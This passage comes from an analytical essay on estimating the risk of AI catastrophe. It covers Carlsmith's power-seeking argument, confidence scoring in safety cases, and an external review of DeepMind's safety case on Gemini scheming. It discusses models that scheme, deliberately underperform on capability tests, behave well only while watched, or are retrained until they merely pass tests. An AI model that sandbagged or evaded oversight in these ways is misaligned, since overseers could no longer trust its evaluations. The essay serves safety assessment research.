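| Timelines: it becomes feasible to build AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 0.62 | 80% | 0.32 |
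| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 0.32 | 90% | 0.15 |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 1.32 | 58% | 0.79 |
| High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 0.62 | 25% | 2.00 |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 1.32 | 5% | 4.32 |
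| Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 0.07 | 40% | 1.32 |
| All six | 5.1% | 4.28 | 0.2% | 8.90 |

The superforecasters consider the first three premises together about 1 bit more probable than Carlsmith does, and the last three about 5.6 bits less probable. Of those 5.6 bits, 3 come from the disempowerment premise and 1.2 from the last premise. Carlsmith considers the last premise substantially a question of philosophy or ethics, so forecasting skill may not help much with it.

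Carlsmith was cautious about his 5% estimate. When he entered low and high estimates for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios that do not fit all six premises. In May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

He himself also names most of the problems with multiplying. When people judge a later premise, they may fail to imagine the earlier ones being true. Adding premises may lower the result because people avoid assigning very high probabilities. And a catastrophe can happen even if some premises are false. For this last reason, he calls estimates based on his premises lower bounds. But he adds that using very few premises can hide how many things have to go wrong.

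As a check, Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. The shorter version does not require strong incentives, so it covers every catastrophe that the longer one covers and some others. Its probability therefore cannot be lower, but Carlsmith's estimate for it is about half a percentage point lower. He rounds both results to 5% and regards small differences as noise. The close agreement isn't independent evidence that the number is right, because he tried to make the two versions consistent.

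### What the superforecasters' numbers show

The superforecasters gave all six premises together a probability of 1%, about five times the product of their medians. Medians can produce such a gap even if every forecaster is consistent, so it is not direct evidence of the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose three forecasters judge two premises. One gives 20% and 20%, another gives 20% and 90%, and the third gives 90% and 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, so the medians multiply to 4%. But the forecasters' own products are 4%, 18% and 18%, with a median of 18%.

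*Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith's account of the results, notes the gap between 1% and 0.2% but doesn't attribute it to a bias. Only the individual answers could show how much of the gap comes from inconsistency. The survey asked forecasters whether the product of their probabilities differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction.

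The superforecasters also gave a 6% probability to an existential catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2200, assuming that AGI exists by 2070. This question differs from the earlier one in more than its lack of stages. The 6% is conditional on the technology arriving by 2070, whereas the 1% is not. The 6% also covers 130 more years and does not require Carlsmith's sequence of events. The technologies differ too, as the forecasters gave AGI a 40% probability of existing by 2070 but gave 80% to the systems in Carlsmith's first premise.

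Multiplying 40% by 6% roughly corrects for one of these differences and gives a 2.4% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and causes a catastrophe by 2200. This is still more than twice the 1%, but the later deadline and the wider range of routes could easily explain the remaining gap. The calculation also multiplies two medians, which has the problem just described. The forecasters may have been inconsistent, but these figures do not prove it, nor do they show whether the forecasters' numbers deserve more trust than those of specialists.

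### Soares's objection and Carlsmith's reply

Nate Soares of MIRI thought that 5% was much too low, and he attributed this partly to the format. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that a person who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up with an overall probability near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between them, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the number of steps.

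Carlsmith's factors have a geometric mean of about 61%, not far from the coin flips that Soares describes. Soares's own figures for the six premises were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which average 94% and multiply to 69%. For the three-premise version he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Some of the difference between the two products is legitimate, because the shorter argument covers more scenarios, but Soares guessed that he too had failed to raise the later probabilities enough.

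Soares wanted forecasters to write the opposite outcome as a conjunction too. Carlsmith had included versions of his argument about avoiding catastrophe, but they restate the same calculation, because in them humanity is safe if any one premise fails. Soares instead supposed that surviving until 2070 requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes the problem seriously and handles it competently. Someone trying to be properly uncertain might give these requirements probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, for a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares did not endorse these numbers, but used them to show that the outcome with the longer list of requirements tends to look unlikely.

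Carlsmith replied to Soares that some arguments are more conjunctive than others. If someone predicts that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, it is right to break the prediction into parts and multiply their probabilities. The skill is in dividing an argument so that its real requirements and the connections between them are clear. If one underlying factor drives several premises, it should be a premise itself. In Trump's case, the forecaster should have asked how likely it was that he was a really effective campaigner.

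Carlsmith also pointed out that the survival argument depends on humanity needing all three conditions. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. So 22.5% is an upper limit on the chance of survival only if each condition is necessary, which is doubtful. His own product, however, is a lower limit on the chance of catastrophe whether or not there are other routes to it, because his premises include the catastrophe itself.

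Carlsmith seems right about the example, and right that no general rule about the number of stages can replace looking at the argument. But his reply doesn't resolve much of Soares's worry, because someone can divide an argument correctly and still give 65% to a premise that deserves 90% given that the earlier ones are true. Carlsmith accepted part of this and was considering a higher probability for disempowerment, to reflect its connection with the trillion-dollar failures before it.

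### Disaster arguments and safety plans

A judge who underrates each of Carlsmith's premises will underestimate the danger, because those premises lead to a catastrophe, but one who underrates each assumption of an alignment method will underestimate the method and so overestimate the danger. Someone who assigns 80% to every item will conclude that a catastrophe requiring six steps has a 26% chance of happening, and that a safety plan with six assumptions has a 26% chance of being sound.

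Ignoring alternative routes has a similar effect, because a disaster can happen in a way nobody listed, and another layer of protection can make up for a false assumption.

Underrating safety plans is sometimes useful caution when deciding whether to deploy a single system, but in a ranking it lowers some methods' scores more than others. Suppose two methods each have a 60% chance that all their assumptions hold. The argument for the first lists 3 assumptions, and the argument for the second lists 12 because its authors worked in more detail. If a judge sets every conditional probability 3% too low in relative terms, the first method comes out at 55% and the second at 42%.

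The second method now looks about 0.4 bits worse, although the two are equally good. The difference is only about 0.04 bits for each of the nine additional assumptions, roughly the effect of writing 95% when the correct probability is 98%. Before trusting a difference like this, a developer could have judges assess both arguments at a similar level of detail, and also estimate the chance that each whole list is true without looking at the individual probabilities.

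## Measuring confidence in structured safety arguments

Safety engineers have spent nearly two decades trying to measure how much confidence a written safety argument deserves, and many want to express it as a probability so they can combine it with test results. Designers of commercial aircraft aim for at most about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but a system that has run for *n* hours without failing has, on that evidence alone, only about an even chance of running for *n* more. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, calculate that it would take around 115,000 years to show that a system meets this target by testing alone. But if engineers are already 95% confident that the software has no critical faults, *n* hours of successful testing make another 10*n* hours without a critical failure likely. That initial confidence has to come from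 an argument about how they built the system.

### The parts of a safety case

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example small enough to follow completely. It starts from a published template for arguing that an AI system cannot help with serious cyberattacks, and expands the part about attacks of a kind nobody has seen before. Developers can't test a model for those in advance, so this part of the argument relies on noticing them quickly.

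A claim is a statement that is either true or false. The main claim in the example is that the developer will need at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the AI system offline. Three subclaims support it: monitoring detects every new attack within one day, staff then revise the safety case within five days, and the system goes offline within one more day. Evidence is a record of something observed or measured, such as a successful test of the shutdown procedure.

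The subclaims don't fully establish the main claim, because the developer might be delayed by a weekend between steps. The argument also needs a side-claim that the steps follow each other without delay. The link between a claim and its evidence can need a side-claim too. For instance, the shutdown test supports the third subclaim only if it resembled a real emergency.

Barrett and colleagues used a framework that Bloomfield and Rushby proposed in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) for safety cases in general. Its reasoning steps should be deductive, meaning that the parent claim must be true if its subclaims and side-claims are. Authors then have to write down whatever they were taking for granted, usually as a side-claim, which some people call an assumption. For early drafts, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a placeholder side-claim that means "something missing here". This is a useful reminder for the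 author, but it would add only one to a count of assumptions, however much is missing.

A defeater is a specific reason for doubt, and Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. Past attacks of new kinds have gone undetected for many weeks, which counts against detection within a day.
- An undermining defeater concerns the quality of the evidence, for example if the records of the shutdown test are incomplete.
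- An undercutting defeater breaks the link between good evidence and the claim. The shutdown test may have gone well, but managers under pressure to keep the system online might not follow the procedure.

### Counting resolved doubts

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed eliminative argumentation, in which authors list reasons to doubt a claim, called defeaters, and become more confident as they eliminate them. They score an argument as "*x* out of *y*", where *y* is the number of defeaters in it and *x* is the number they have resolved. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) stress in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* that this score is not a probability.

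Suppose a team measures confidence in its shutdown procedure by the share of listed doubts it has resolved, and it has resolved eight out of ten. A visitor then points out that nobody has tried the procedure at night. The score drops to 8 out of 11, although the procedure hasn't changed and the team now knows more about it. If a night test succeeds, the score rises to 9 out of 11. Another team that thought of only three doubts and resolved them all would have a perfect score of 3 out of 3.

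Reporting both the number of resolved doubts and the total is better than reporting only their ratio, because readers can see when a list is as short as three. But nobody has defined how much confidence each resolved doubt should add, so readers can't tell from these counts whether 28 out of 30 is better than 3 out of 3. The score also depends on how finely a team divides its doubts. If a team that has resolved 8 out of 10 splits one of the resolved doubts into five smaller ones, its score becomes 12 out of 14.

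According to Diemert and colleagues, researchers also disagree about whether resolving a doubt should add any confidence. On one view, it only returns the argument to where it was before anyone raised the doubt. On the other, finding and resolving the doubt deserves some credit. The second view seems right when the doubt was serious and could easily have turned out to be justified. Resolving a doubt that nobody took seriously should add almost nothing, but a count of resolved doubts treats both kinds alike.

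### Two formulas and seven components

Assurance 2.0 originally offered two ways to calculate confidence in a claim *C* from its side-claim *W* and its subclaims *S*₁ to *S*ₙ. The product method multiplies:

P(*C*) = P(*W*) × P(*S*₁) × … × P(*S*ₙ)

The sum-of-doubts method gives a lower limit. The doubt about a claim is 1 minus its probability, and the doubt about *C* is at most the sum of the doubts about everything that supports it:

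P(*C*) ≥ P(*W*) + P(*S*₁) + … + P(*S*ₙ) − *n*

Barrett and colleagues applied both to the seven-day claim, using sample values for its seven components.

| Component | Confidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects new attacks within one day, given the evidence | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Side-claim for that evidence | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Staff revise the safety case within five days, given the evidence | 0.9 | 0.1 |
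| Side-claim for that evidence | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The system goes offline within one day, given the evidence | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Side-claim that the shutdown test was realistic | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Side-claim that the steps follow without delay | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The seven confidences multiply to 0.17, which Barrett and colleagues round to 0.2. The doubts add up to 1.5, so the lower limit is −0.5, which they report as 0 because a probability can't be negative. The sum of the doubts equals the score that weights each assumption by 1 − *p*, so it is also the expected number of false components.

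The sum-of-doubts limit holds however the claims are related. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly write that it assumes the claims are independent, which only the product method requires. The chance that at least one of several claims is wrong is never more than the sum of their separate chances of being wrong. It equals that sum when no two claims can be wrong together, which is different from independence. For example, two independent doubts of 10% give a 19% chance that at least one is justified, not 20%.

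If we don't know how the seven components are related, the probability that they all hold could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6, the confidence in the weakest component. Multiplying the seven confidences gives 0.17, which is within that range, but using this figure assumes that the components are independent, and that assumption is not one of the seven.

Barrett and colleagues also calculated that 95% confidence in the seven-day claim would require about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components, whichever method one uses. They expect such values to be extremely difficult to reach for any claim in the example, which is only a small part of a safety case. By the product method, a case with 100 equally probable components would need about 99.95% for each to reach 95% overall.

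The numbers are more useful for deciding what to work on next. If the developer showed that the doubt about slow detection was unfounded, raising the first component from 0.6 to 0.85, the product would rise from 0.17 to 0.25. Settling the doubt about managers under pressure would raise the fifth component from 0.8 to 0.9, but the product only to 0.20. Bloomfield and Rushby recommended using their calculations for such comparisons and advised against relying on the absolute values.

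### Why thorough cases score lower

With either method, adding a claim with any uncertainty lowers confidence in the whole case. Barrett and colleagues conclude that safety cases with more claims will tend to score lower, even though they may simply be more thorough.

For example, if assessors give every component 95%, a case with 7 components gets 70% overall, and one that makes the same argument in 14 smaller steps gets 49%. This is the multiple-stage fallacy again, since the smaller steps should get higher probabilities.

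Bloomfield and Rushby addressed this with an adjustment factor, *f*, which lets assessors raise the calculated confidence when an argument takes many small and well-justified steps. In this example it would have to be about 1.43. Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are ad hoc and subjective, and make the result harder to reproduce. They would at least require a written justification. I agree with the objection. An assessor who knows that the factor should be 1.43 must already have a view about the overall confidence, and could report it directly. The factor is also easy to abuse, since a developer under pressure to release a system can always find reasons to call its steps well justified.

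### The same three numbers, six answers

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either of the two formulas for general use, because both produce very low values near the top of the argument and mostly ignore its shape. They now choose a formula according to how the subclaims support the parent claim. The table shows the results for three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

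| How the subclaims support the parent | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and nobody knows how they are related | 1 minus the sum of doubts | at least 0.55 |
| All are needed, and they are independent | product | 0.61 |
| Each builds on the ones before | chain rule, with 0.89 and 0.95 as the conditional values | 0.76 |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part of the concern | average | 0.85 |
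| One covers everything that the others cover | maximum | 0.90 |
| Each independently supports the whole claim | 1 minus the product of doubts | 0.997 |

The remaining doubt ranges from 45% to 0.3% depending on the argument's structure, so identifying the right structure matters far more than choosing between 0.8 and 0.85 for one subclaim. Accounting for structure improves on the old method, which treated a backup and an extra requirement alike.

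Averaging the confidence in subclaims makes overconfidence easier. Bloomfield and Rushby use averages for arguments that go through a list of hazards, weighting each hazard by its share of the risk. Such an average gives the probability that the system can cope with whichever hazard it meets. But if the parent claim is that the system can cope with all three hazards on a list, and confidence in the weakest subclaim is 0.8, the parent claim's probability can't be higher than 0.8, so an average of 0.85 is too high.

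Even under the new method, extra support can lower a score. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, engineers are 95% confident from testing that a program contains no unreachable code, and 90% confident from a separate analysis of the code. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply by 90% for the side-claim that the two methods really are diverse and independent, which gives about 89.5%, less than the 95% from testing alone. The calculation treats the evidence as worthless if the side-claim is false, even though the engineers would still have their test results.

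They also revisited the seven-day claim, using the chain rule because detection, revision and shutdown build on one another. They argue that the old product was exact in this case because the subclaims are already conditional. The revision subclaim presupposes detection, since staff have to revise the safety case within five days of detecting an attack. But this only fixes when the five days begin. The chain rule requires the probability that revision works given that monitoring works, and a company whose monitoring works is probably better run than average. The product is exact only if the assessors took this into account when they chose their numbers.

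### Shared causes

Barrett and colleagues point out that all three steps might depend on the same budget and team. A Bayesian network can represent this shared dependence. It is a diagram with an arrow from each uncertain fact to the facts that depend directly on it, and a table of probabilities for each fact.

Suppose one team handles detection, revision and shutdown, and there is an 80% chance that it has enough staff. Each task has a 95% chance of success if it does and a 45% chance if it doesn't. Once the staffing is known, the tasks are independent. Overall, each task has an 85% chance of success, and someone who saw only the three 85% figures would multiply them.

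| Question | Treating the tasks as independent | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| Do all three tasks succeed? | 61% | 70% |
| Do all three tasks fail? | 0.3% | 3.3% |
| Does detection work, if a shutdown drill has just failed? | 85% | 58% |

Ignoring the shared cause makes the seven-day claim look worse than it is, because that claim needs all three tasks. If the tasks were three backups, any one of which was enough, ignoring the shared cause would understate the risk of total failure by a factor of ten. The last row is perhaps the most useful in practice. A failed drill suggests that the team is short of staff, which is a reason to worry about detection too. The product method cannot account for this.

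The network needs seven probabilities where the product method needs three, and someone must first notice the shared cause. Bloomfield and Rushby note that software can't derive a useful network from a safety case, because the argument doesn't show such dependencies. They recommend drawing a network only for steps with complex dependencies. They also admit that the probabilities in their example were "plucked from the air", and think such models are mainly useful for trying out different values.

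Dempster–Shafer theory, another popular basis for measuring confidence, lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. An assessor might assign 0.6 to a claim being true and 0.1 to its being false, and leave 0.3 uncommitted. Belief in the claim is then 0.6, and its plausibility, the most that the evidence allows, is 0.9. This separates a claim with strong evidence on both sides from one that nobody has studied, which seems helpful for alignment, where many assumptions are of the second kind. However, researchers have proposed many rules for combining assessments, and these can give very different results for the same argument. Bloomfield and Rushby reject the approach for their framework because it mixes whether an argument is sound with how strong it is.

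### Whether the methods work

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, of NASA, examined 12 published methods for quantifying confidence in safety arguments. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or something similar, five used Bayesian networks and one used weighted averages. According to a summary by Diemert and colleagues, Graydon and Holloway had minimal success reproducing the worked examples, or found that the methods gave implausible results. They also found that proponents usually illustrated a method with an example instead of testing it in a controlled experiment or against historical cases.

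In one example, a system is considered safe if its designers have eliminated every hazard on a list. The assessors are 85% confident that the list is complete, and the method under examination gave 89.5% confidence in the system's safety. When Graydon and Holloway lowered the confidence in the list to 0.01%, the method still gave 86.4%. An assessor who was almost certain that the designers had missed some hazards would therefore have reported nearly the same confidence in the system's safety.

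Another of their examples is about granularity. Two subclaims with confidences of 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If an author replaces the first with ten smaller subclaims, also at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%, although the weak subclaim is still at 50%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived and reply that confidence in each smaller piece would be lower. A better reply is that, under their own weighted formula, the average stays at 72.5% if the ten pieces share the weight of the subclaim they replace.

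The main defence of these numbers is that Assurance 2.0 produces them only after people have checked that an argument is logically sound and have dealt with its defeaters. Assessors would already have rejected an argument with a hopeless hazard list or a subclaim that was probably false. This rules out the most absurd results, but it means that the earlier checks catch most of the bad arguments, and nobody seems to have tested whether the resulting numbers predict anything.

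Published examples can still be hard to reproduce. In Bloomfield and Rushby's network for software testing, a faulty program passes its tests with probability 5% if the method of judging the results is correct, and 30% if it is not. They report an overall pass rate of 33.07% for faulty programs, but a weighted average of 5% and 30% cannot exceed 30%. Presumably one of the printed figures is wrong. This doesn't affect their general argument, but a developer who relied on such a calculation to release a system would need someone to check it.

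Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on real safety cases or similar documents. The interviewees most often used review by colleagues, searches for defeaters, and checklists. Thirteen had negative views of quantitative methods, 5 had no clear opinion and 1 was positive. Many doubted that anyone could reduce qualitative information to a single number, or that the results would be trustworthy. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful probabilities for them.

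The researchers recruited participants through their professional networks, so the exact proportions mean little. The interviews also show what practitioners trust, which may differ from what works. Reviewers can miss things too, and qualitative review makes their disagreements harder to notice. Still, people who sign off on dangerous systems have had years to adopt these methods, and most of those interviewed have chosen not to.

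### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined the safety case using Assurance 2.0 in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. Their only contact with DeepMind was a clarification at the start and a chance to comment on a draft. Bloomfield helped create Assurance 2.0, so the reviewers were not entirely neutral about the method.

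The safety case has two main premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of itself and its circumstances that it could use.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, because it did badly on tests of both.

The second premise contains a backup, because the conclusion follows if either ability is missing. If an assessor were 90% confident that the model lacks each ability, and the two judgements were independent, the second premise would have a probability of 99%. But both judgements could be wrong for the same reason. A model that deliberately underperformed on the tests would appear to lack both abilities, and the reviewers note that DeepMind did not rule this out. The backup also doesn't make the first premise more likely, so someone who gave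 that premise 70% could have at most 70% confidence in the argument, however convincing the tests were.

The reviewers had trouble establishing what the conclusion was. The safety case doesn't define "severe harm". Elsewhere, DeepMind describes it as harm serious enough "to significantly harm humanity" and leaves the exact threshold to society. The reviewers had to set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Nor could they tell whether the system was the model alone or the model with its tools, memory and monitoring. The probability of the conclusion could differ greatly between these readings, so a single probability would have meant little.

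DeepMind listed several defeaters to its own argument but expected the case to hold in the near future. It did not estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable. It also did not estimate its confidence in the conclusion or how much confidence the decision required. The reviewers didn't calculate confidence either, because under their framework, the argument must be sound and its defeaters resolved first. They did rate the strength of the evidence in words, judging that the test results gave moderate support to the claim that the model does badly on these particular tasks and weak support to the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in use.

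The first premise depends partly on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind infers from this that an AI system under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers found no detailed evidence for this, only a short comparison with human employees, so they looked for historical counterexamples, including two in which nobody was hiding anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

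Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so only CrowdStrike qualifies. DeepMind could also reply that both were accidents, while its argument concerns deliberate sabotage at a company with different controls. But if a harmful change can pass ordinary checks by accident, somebody could probably get a similar change through on purpose and make it look like an accident. One clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim as DeepMind worded it, and a narrower claim would need evidence about the controls DeepMind uses.

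Some of the other complaints matter less. For example, the reviewers list the "or" in the second premise as a departure from their notation, but an argument with a backup can be good. They praise DeepMind for stating its argument and some of its defeaters more openly than most developers do, and they attribute the gaps to the state of the field. Ranking developers by the number of open defeaters would put DeepMind behind any company that had published nothing.

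Even a complete safety case might not help if the people making the decision don't understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that this problem is becoming more common as developers work faster and use AI to write their documents. They propose asking decision-makers to show they can explain the argument, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They have designed tests for this but have not yet given them to anyone.

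### What a deployment argument leaves out

Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on deployment. They also found a gap in the cyberattack template that Barrett and colleagues expanded. The template includes evidence for its claim that the AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim, so Barrett and colleagues had to invent one for their example.

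Feakins and colleagues illustrate their main criticism with aircraft engines. Manufacturers test engines, for example against bird strikes, but an engine is safe mainly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development. They also disagree with a suggestion that arguments about a developer's organisation and culture matter only for less capable systems. They think such arguments become more important as systems become more capable and harder to understand. They warn that without a real process of managing risk behind it, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document used merely to approve what the developer was going to do anyway.

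No formula for confidence can detect this kind of omission. Leaving out a claim has the same effect as giving it a probability of 1 in the product method or a doubt of 0 in the sum of doubts. If the seven-day claim also depends on the developer having kept enough trained staff, and nobody writes this down, both methods give the same result as if the staffing were certain.

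## Whether an assumption can be tested in time and whether its failure would be noticed

Two assumptions that each have a 90% chance of being true can deserve very different amounts of worry, even though a score based on probability alone would be the same for both. A week of testing might reveal that one is false, while the failure of the other might go unnoticed until the system has done something its developers can't undo.

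The table of candidate scores includes testability and noticeability as separate weights. From here on, testability means the chance that tests would catch a false assumption before high-stakes use. Noticeability is the chance that overseers would see a failure in time to prevent irreversible harm. An assumption can score high on one and low on the other. Nobody can fully test in advance how millions of people will try to misuse a new model, but many of their attempts will show up in the logs within days. A laboratory can test whether a model gives correct doses for rare drugs, but if it gives a slightly wrong dose in use, the patient's doctor may never connect the harm with the model.

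Both weights depend on deadlines. A test that takes three years can't inform a decision about next month's release. Somebody can still correct an error in a draft report when they reread it, but they would have to catch the deletion of the only backup before it happens.

*Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 UK AI Security Institute (AISI) study by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in operation, and investigating incidents afterwards. Audits help test assumptions, and monitoring helps people notice when an assumption fails. Investigations help people notice failures only if the first incident is mild enough to leave time to prevent a worse one.

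### The remaining danger

The two weights combine with the chance that the assumption is false:

Remaining danger = P(false) × P(tests miss it) × P(not noticed in time)

Each factor is conditional on something different:

- P(false) is the probability that the assumption is false in the conditions of use, as judged before the tests.
- P(tests miss it) is the probability that it passes every test, given that it is false.
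- P(not noticed in time) is the probability that overseers see the failure too late or never, given that the assumption is false and the tests missed it.

By the chain rule, the product is the probability that the assumption is false and nobody finds out in time. This supposes that developers act on what they find. It also leaves out how bad the harm would be.

Suppose assumption A has a 30% chance of being false. If it is false, tests have a 90% chance of showing this, and if they miss it, overseers have a 50% chance of noticing the failure in time. Assumption B has a 5% chance of being false, but no test can show that it is false and nobody would notice the failure.

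| Assumption | P(false) | P(tests miss it) | P(not noticed in time) | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.015 |
| B | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |

By probability alone, A is six times as bad as B. By remaining danger, B is more than three times as bad as A.

Forgetting the condition on the last factor is easy and can make the answer badly wrong. Suppose 90% of the ways A could be false are blatant and 10% are subtle, and both the tests and the overseers would catch every blatant failure and miss every subtle one. Someone who uses the overseers' overall detection rate of 90% will calculate 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.10, or 0.003. But the overseers would miss every failure that gets past the tests, so the correct figure is 0.30 × 0.10 × 1, or 0.03. Tests and monitors often miss the same failures, especially when the same people design both.

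The sum of the remaining dangers on a list is the expected number of such failures and an upper limit on the chance of at least one.

### What it means to pass a test

Once the tests are over, the middle factor no longer applies, and the test result changes P(false) instead. Suppose the safety of 1,000 systems depends on an assumption like A, which is false for 300 of them. The tests catch 270 of those 300, and the 700 systems for which it is true all pass. Of the 730 that pass, 30 have a false assumption, so passing lowers the chance that A is false from 30% to about 4%.

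If the tests catch only 20% of the cases where the assumption is false, they stop 60 systems and miss 240. Then 940 systems pass, and the assumption is false for about 26% of them. The test report for each of these systems shows a pass whatever the catch rate, but its value depends on that rate, which the report may not include.

If A passes the better tests, its remaining danger is 0.04 × 0.5, or about 0.02. This is slightly higher than the 0.015 calculated before testing, because that figure included a 27% chance that the tests would stop the release. If A passes the weaker tests, its remaining danger is about 0.13, well above B's 0.05. Before testing, A is better than B only if the tests catch more than two thirds of the cases where the assumption is false.

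The danger is higher if developers keep retraining a failed system until it passes. If every retrained version is as good as a fresh start, some version always reaches the public, and the danger rises from 0.015 to 0.02. The danger rises further if retraining mostly teaches systems to pass the test. In the extreme case, all 270 failed systems pass the second time although the assumption is still false for each of them. The developers then release all 1,000 systems, including the 300 with the fault, just as they would have without testing.

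Developers can estimate the share of flaws that testing catches by planting some deliberately. They train some models to have a known flaw, give them to testers who don't know which models have it, and count how many of the flawed models the testers identify. This is much better than guessing, but tests may catch fewer of the flaws that matter most, which are the ones nobody knows how to plant.

### Assumptions that anyone can try to disprove

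Cryptographers can't prove most of the assumptions they rely on, so they have studied how to show that one is false. Naor's *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003) proposes classifying assumptions by how hard they are to falsify through a public challenge. The assumption that nobody can factor large numbers ranks as easy to falsify. A judge multiplies two large secret primes, publishes the product and offers a prize for the factors. To check an answer, the judge only needs to multiply the two numbers submitted.

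Naor's three classes are efficiently falsifiable, falsifiable and somewhat falsifiable. Roughly, an assumption is efficiently falsifiable if setting the challenge and checking an answer take little work, even when the attack on the assumption rarely succeeds. For a merely falsifiable assumption, the work can grow as the attack becomes less reliable. For a somewhat falsifiable one, the judge may even have to run the attacker's program. Some assumptions, such as knowledge assumptions, don't fit any of these classes. Under a knowledge assumption, whoever produces a certain output must know a certain secret. To refute it, somebody would have to show that a program produces the output and that no method could extract the secret from the program, and no judge has an efficient way to check that.

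Widely used tools can also lack a good challenge. Naor considered the most outstanding open problem to be designing an efficient block cipher (an algorithm that encrypts data in fixed-size chunks) whose security somebody could challenge in this way.

Naor considers a security proof interesting if it derives a requirement that apparently can't be efficiently falsified from an assumption that can be. This is a more precise version of the advice in Yudkowsky's dialogue. In alignment, the claim "the reward model agrees with fresh ratings on these 500 tasks" is easy to falsify, but "the model pursues what its developers intend" is not. Very few arguments derive the second claim from the first without adding an assumption that is as hard to falsify as the second claim itself.

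An unclaimed prize for refuting an assumption is also weaker evidence for that assumption than it seems, because whoever can refute it may prefer to keep that secret. An intelligence agency that learned to factor large numbers, for example, would probably use the method to read encrypted messages rather than claim the money. Even an efficiently falsifiable assumption can therefore fail without the public finding out, so it needs a separate weight for how likely its failure is to be noticed.

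### Deciding in advance what to watch for

RAND, an American research organisation, developed a planning method that addresses the same two concerns and involves no multiplication. James Dewar and colleagues designed Assumption-Based Planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when many of the army's long-standing assumptions were about to fail. They described it in a 1993 report, and Dewar expanded it into a book in 2002.

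Planners start by listing the assumptions behind a plan. They look for those that are load-bearing, meaning that their failure would force significant changes to the plan, and vulnerable, meaning that some plausible event could make them fail within the plan's lifetime. For these, the planners prepare three things:

- signposts: events or thresholds that would show that the assumption is becoming more vulnerable or has failed
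- shaping actions: steps that make the assumption more likely to hold
- hedging actions: steps that prepare the organisation in case it fails.

The remaining-danger formula leaves out severity, but the load-bearing test partly makes up for this by removing assumptions whose failure would hardly matter. Signposts make failures more noticeable because people must decide early what they would count as bad news. Otherwise, they could explain away each new observation. For instance, a developer who relies on reading a model's reasoning could use the hardest problem a new model solves without writing out any reasoning as a signpost, and set a difficulty level at which the safety argument has to change.

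Signposts work well for assumptions that fail gradually or through public events. They are much less useful if the failure hides the sign, as when a model behaves well only while someone is watching.

### Multiplying scores in the car industry

Engineers have multiplied scores for risk and detection for decades. In failure mode and effects analysis, which the US military introduced in the late 1940s, a team lists the ways each part of a product could fail. In the version that became standard among car manufacturers, the team scores each failure from 1 to 10 on each of severity, likelihood of occurrence and difficulty of detection. It then multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000. Teams often worked on the failures with the highest numbers first.

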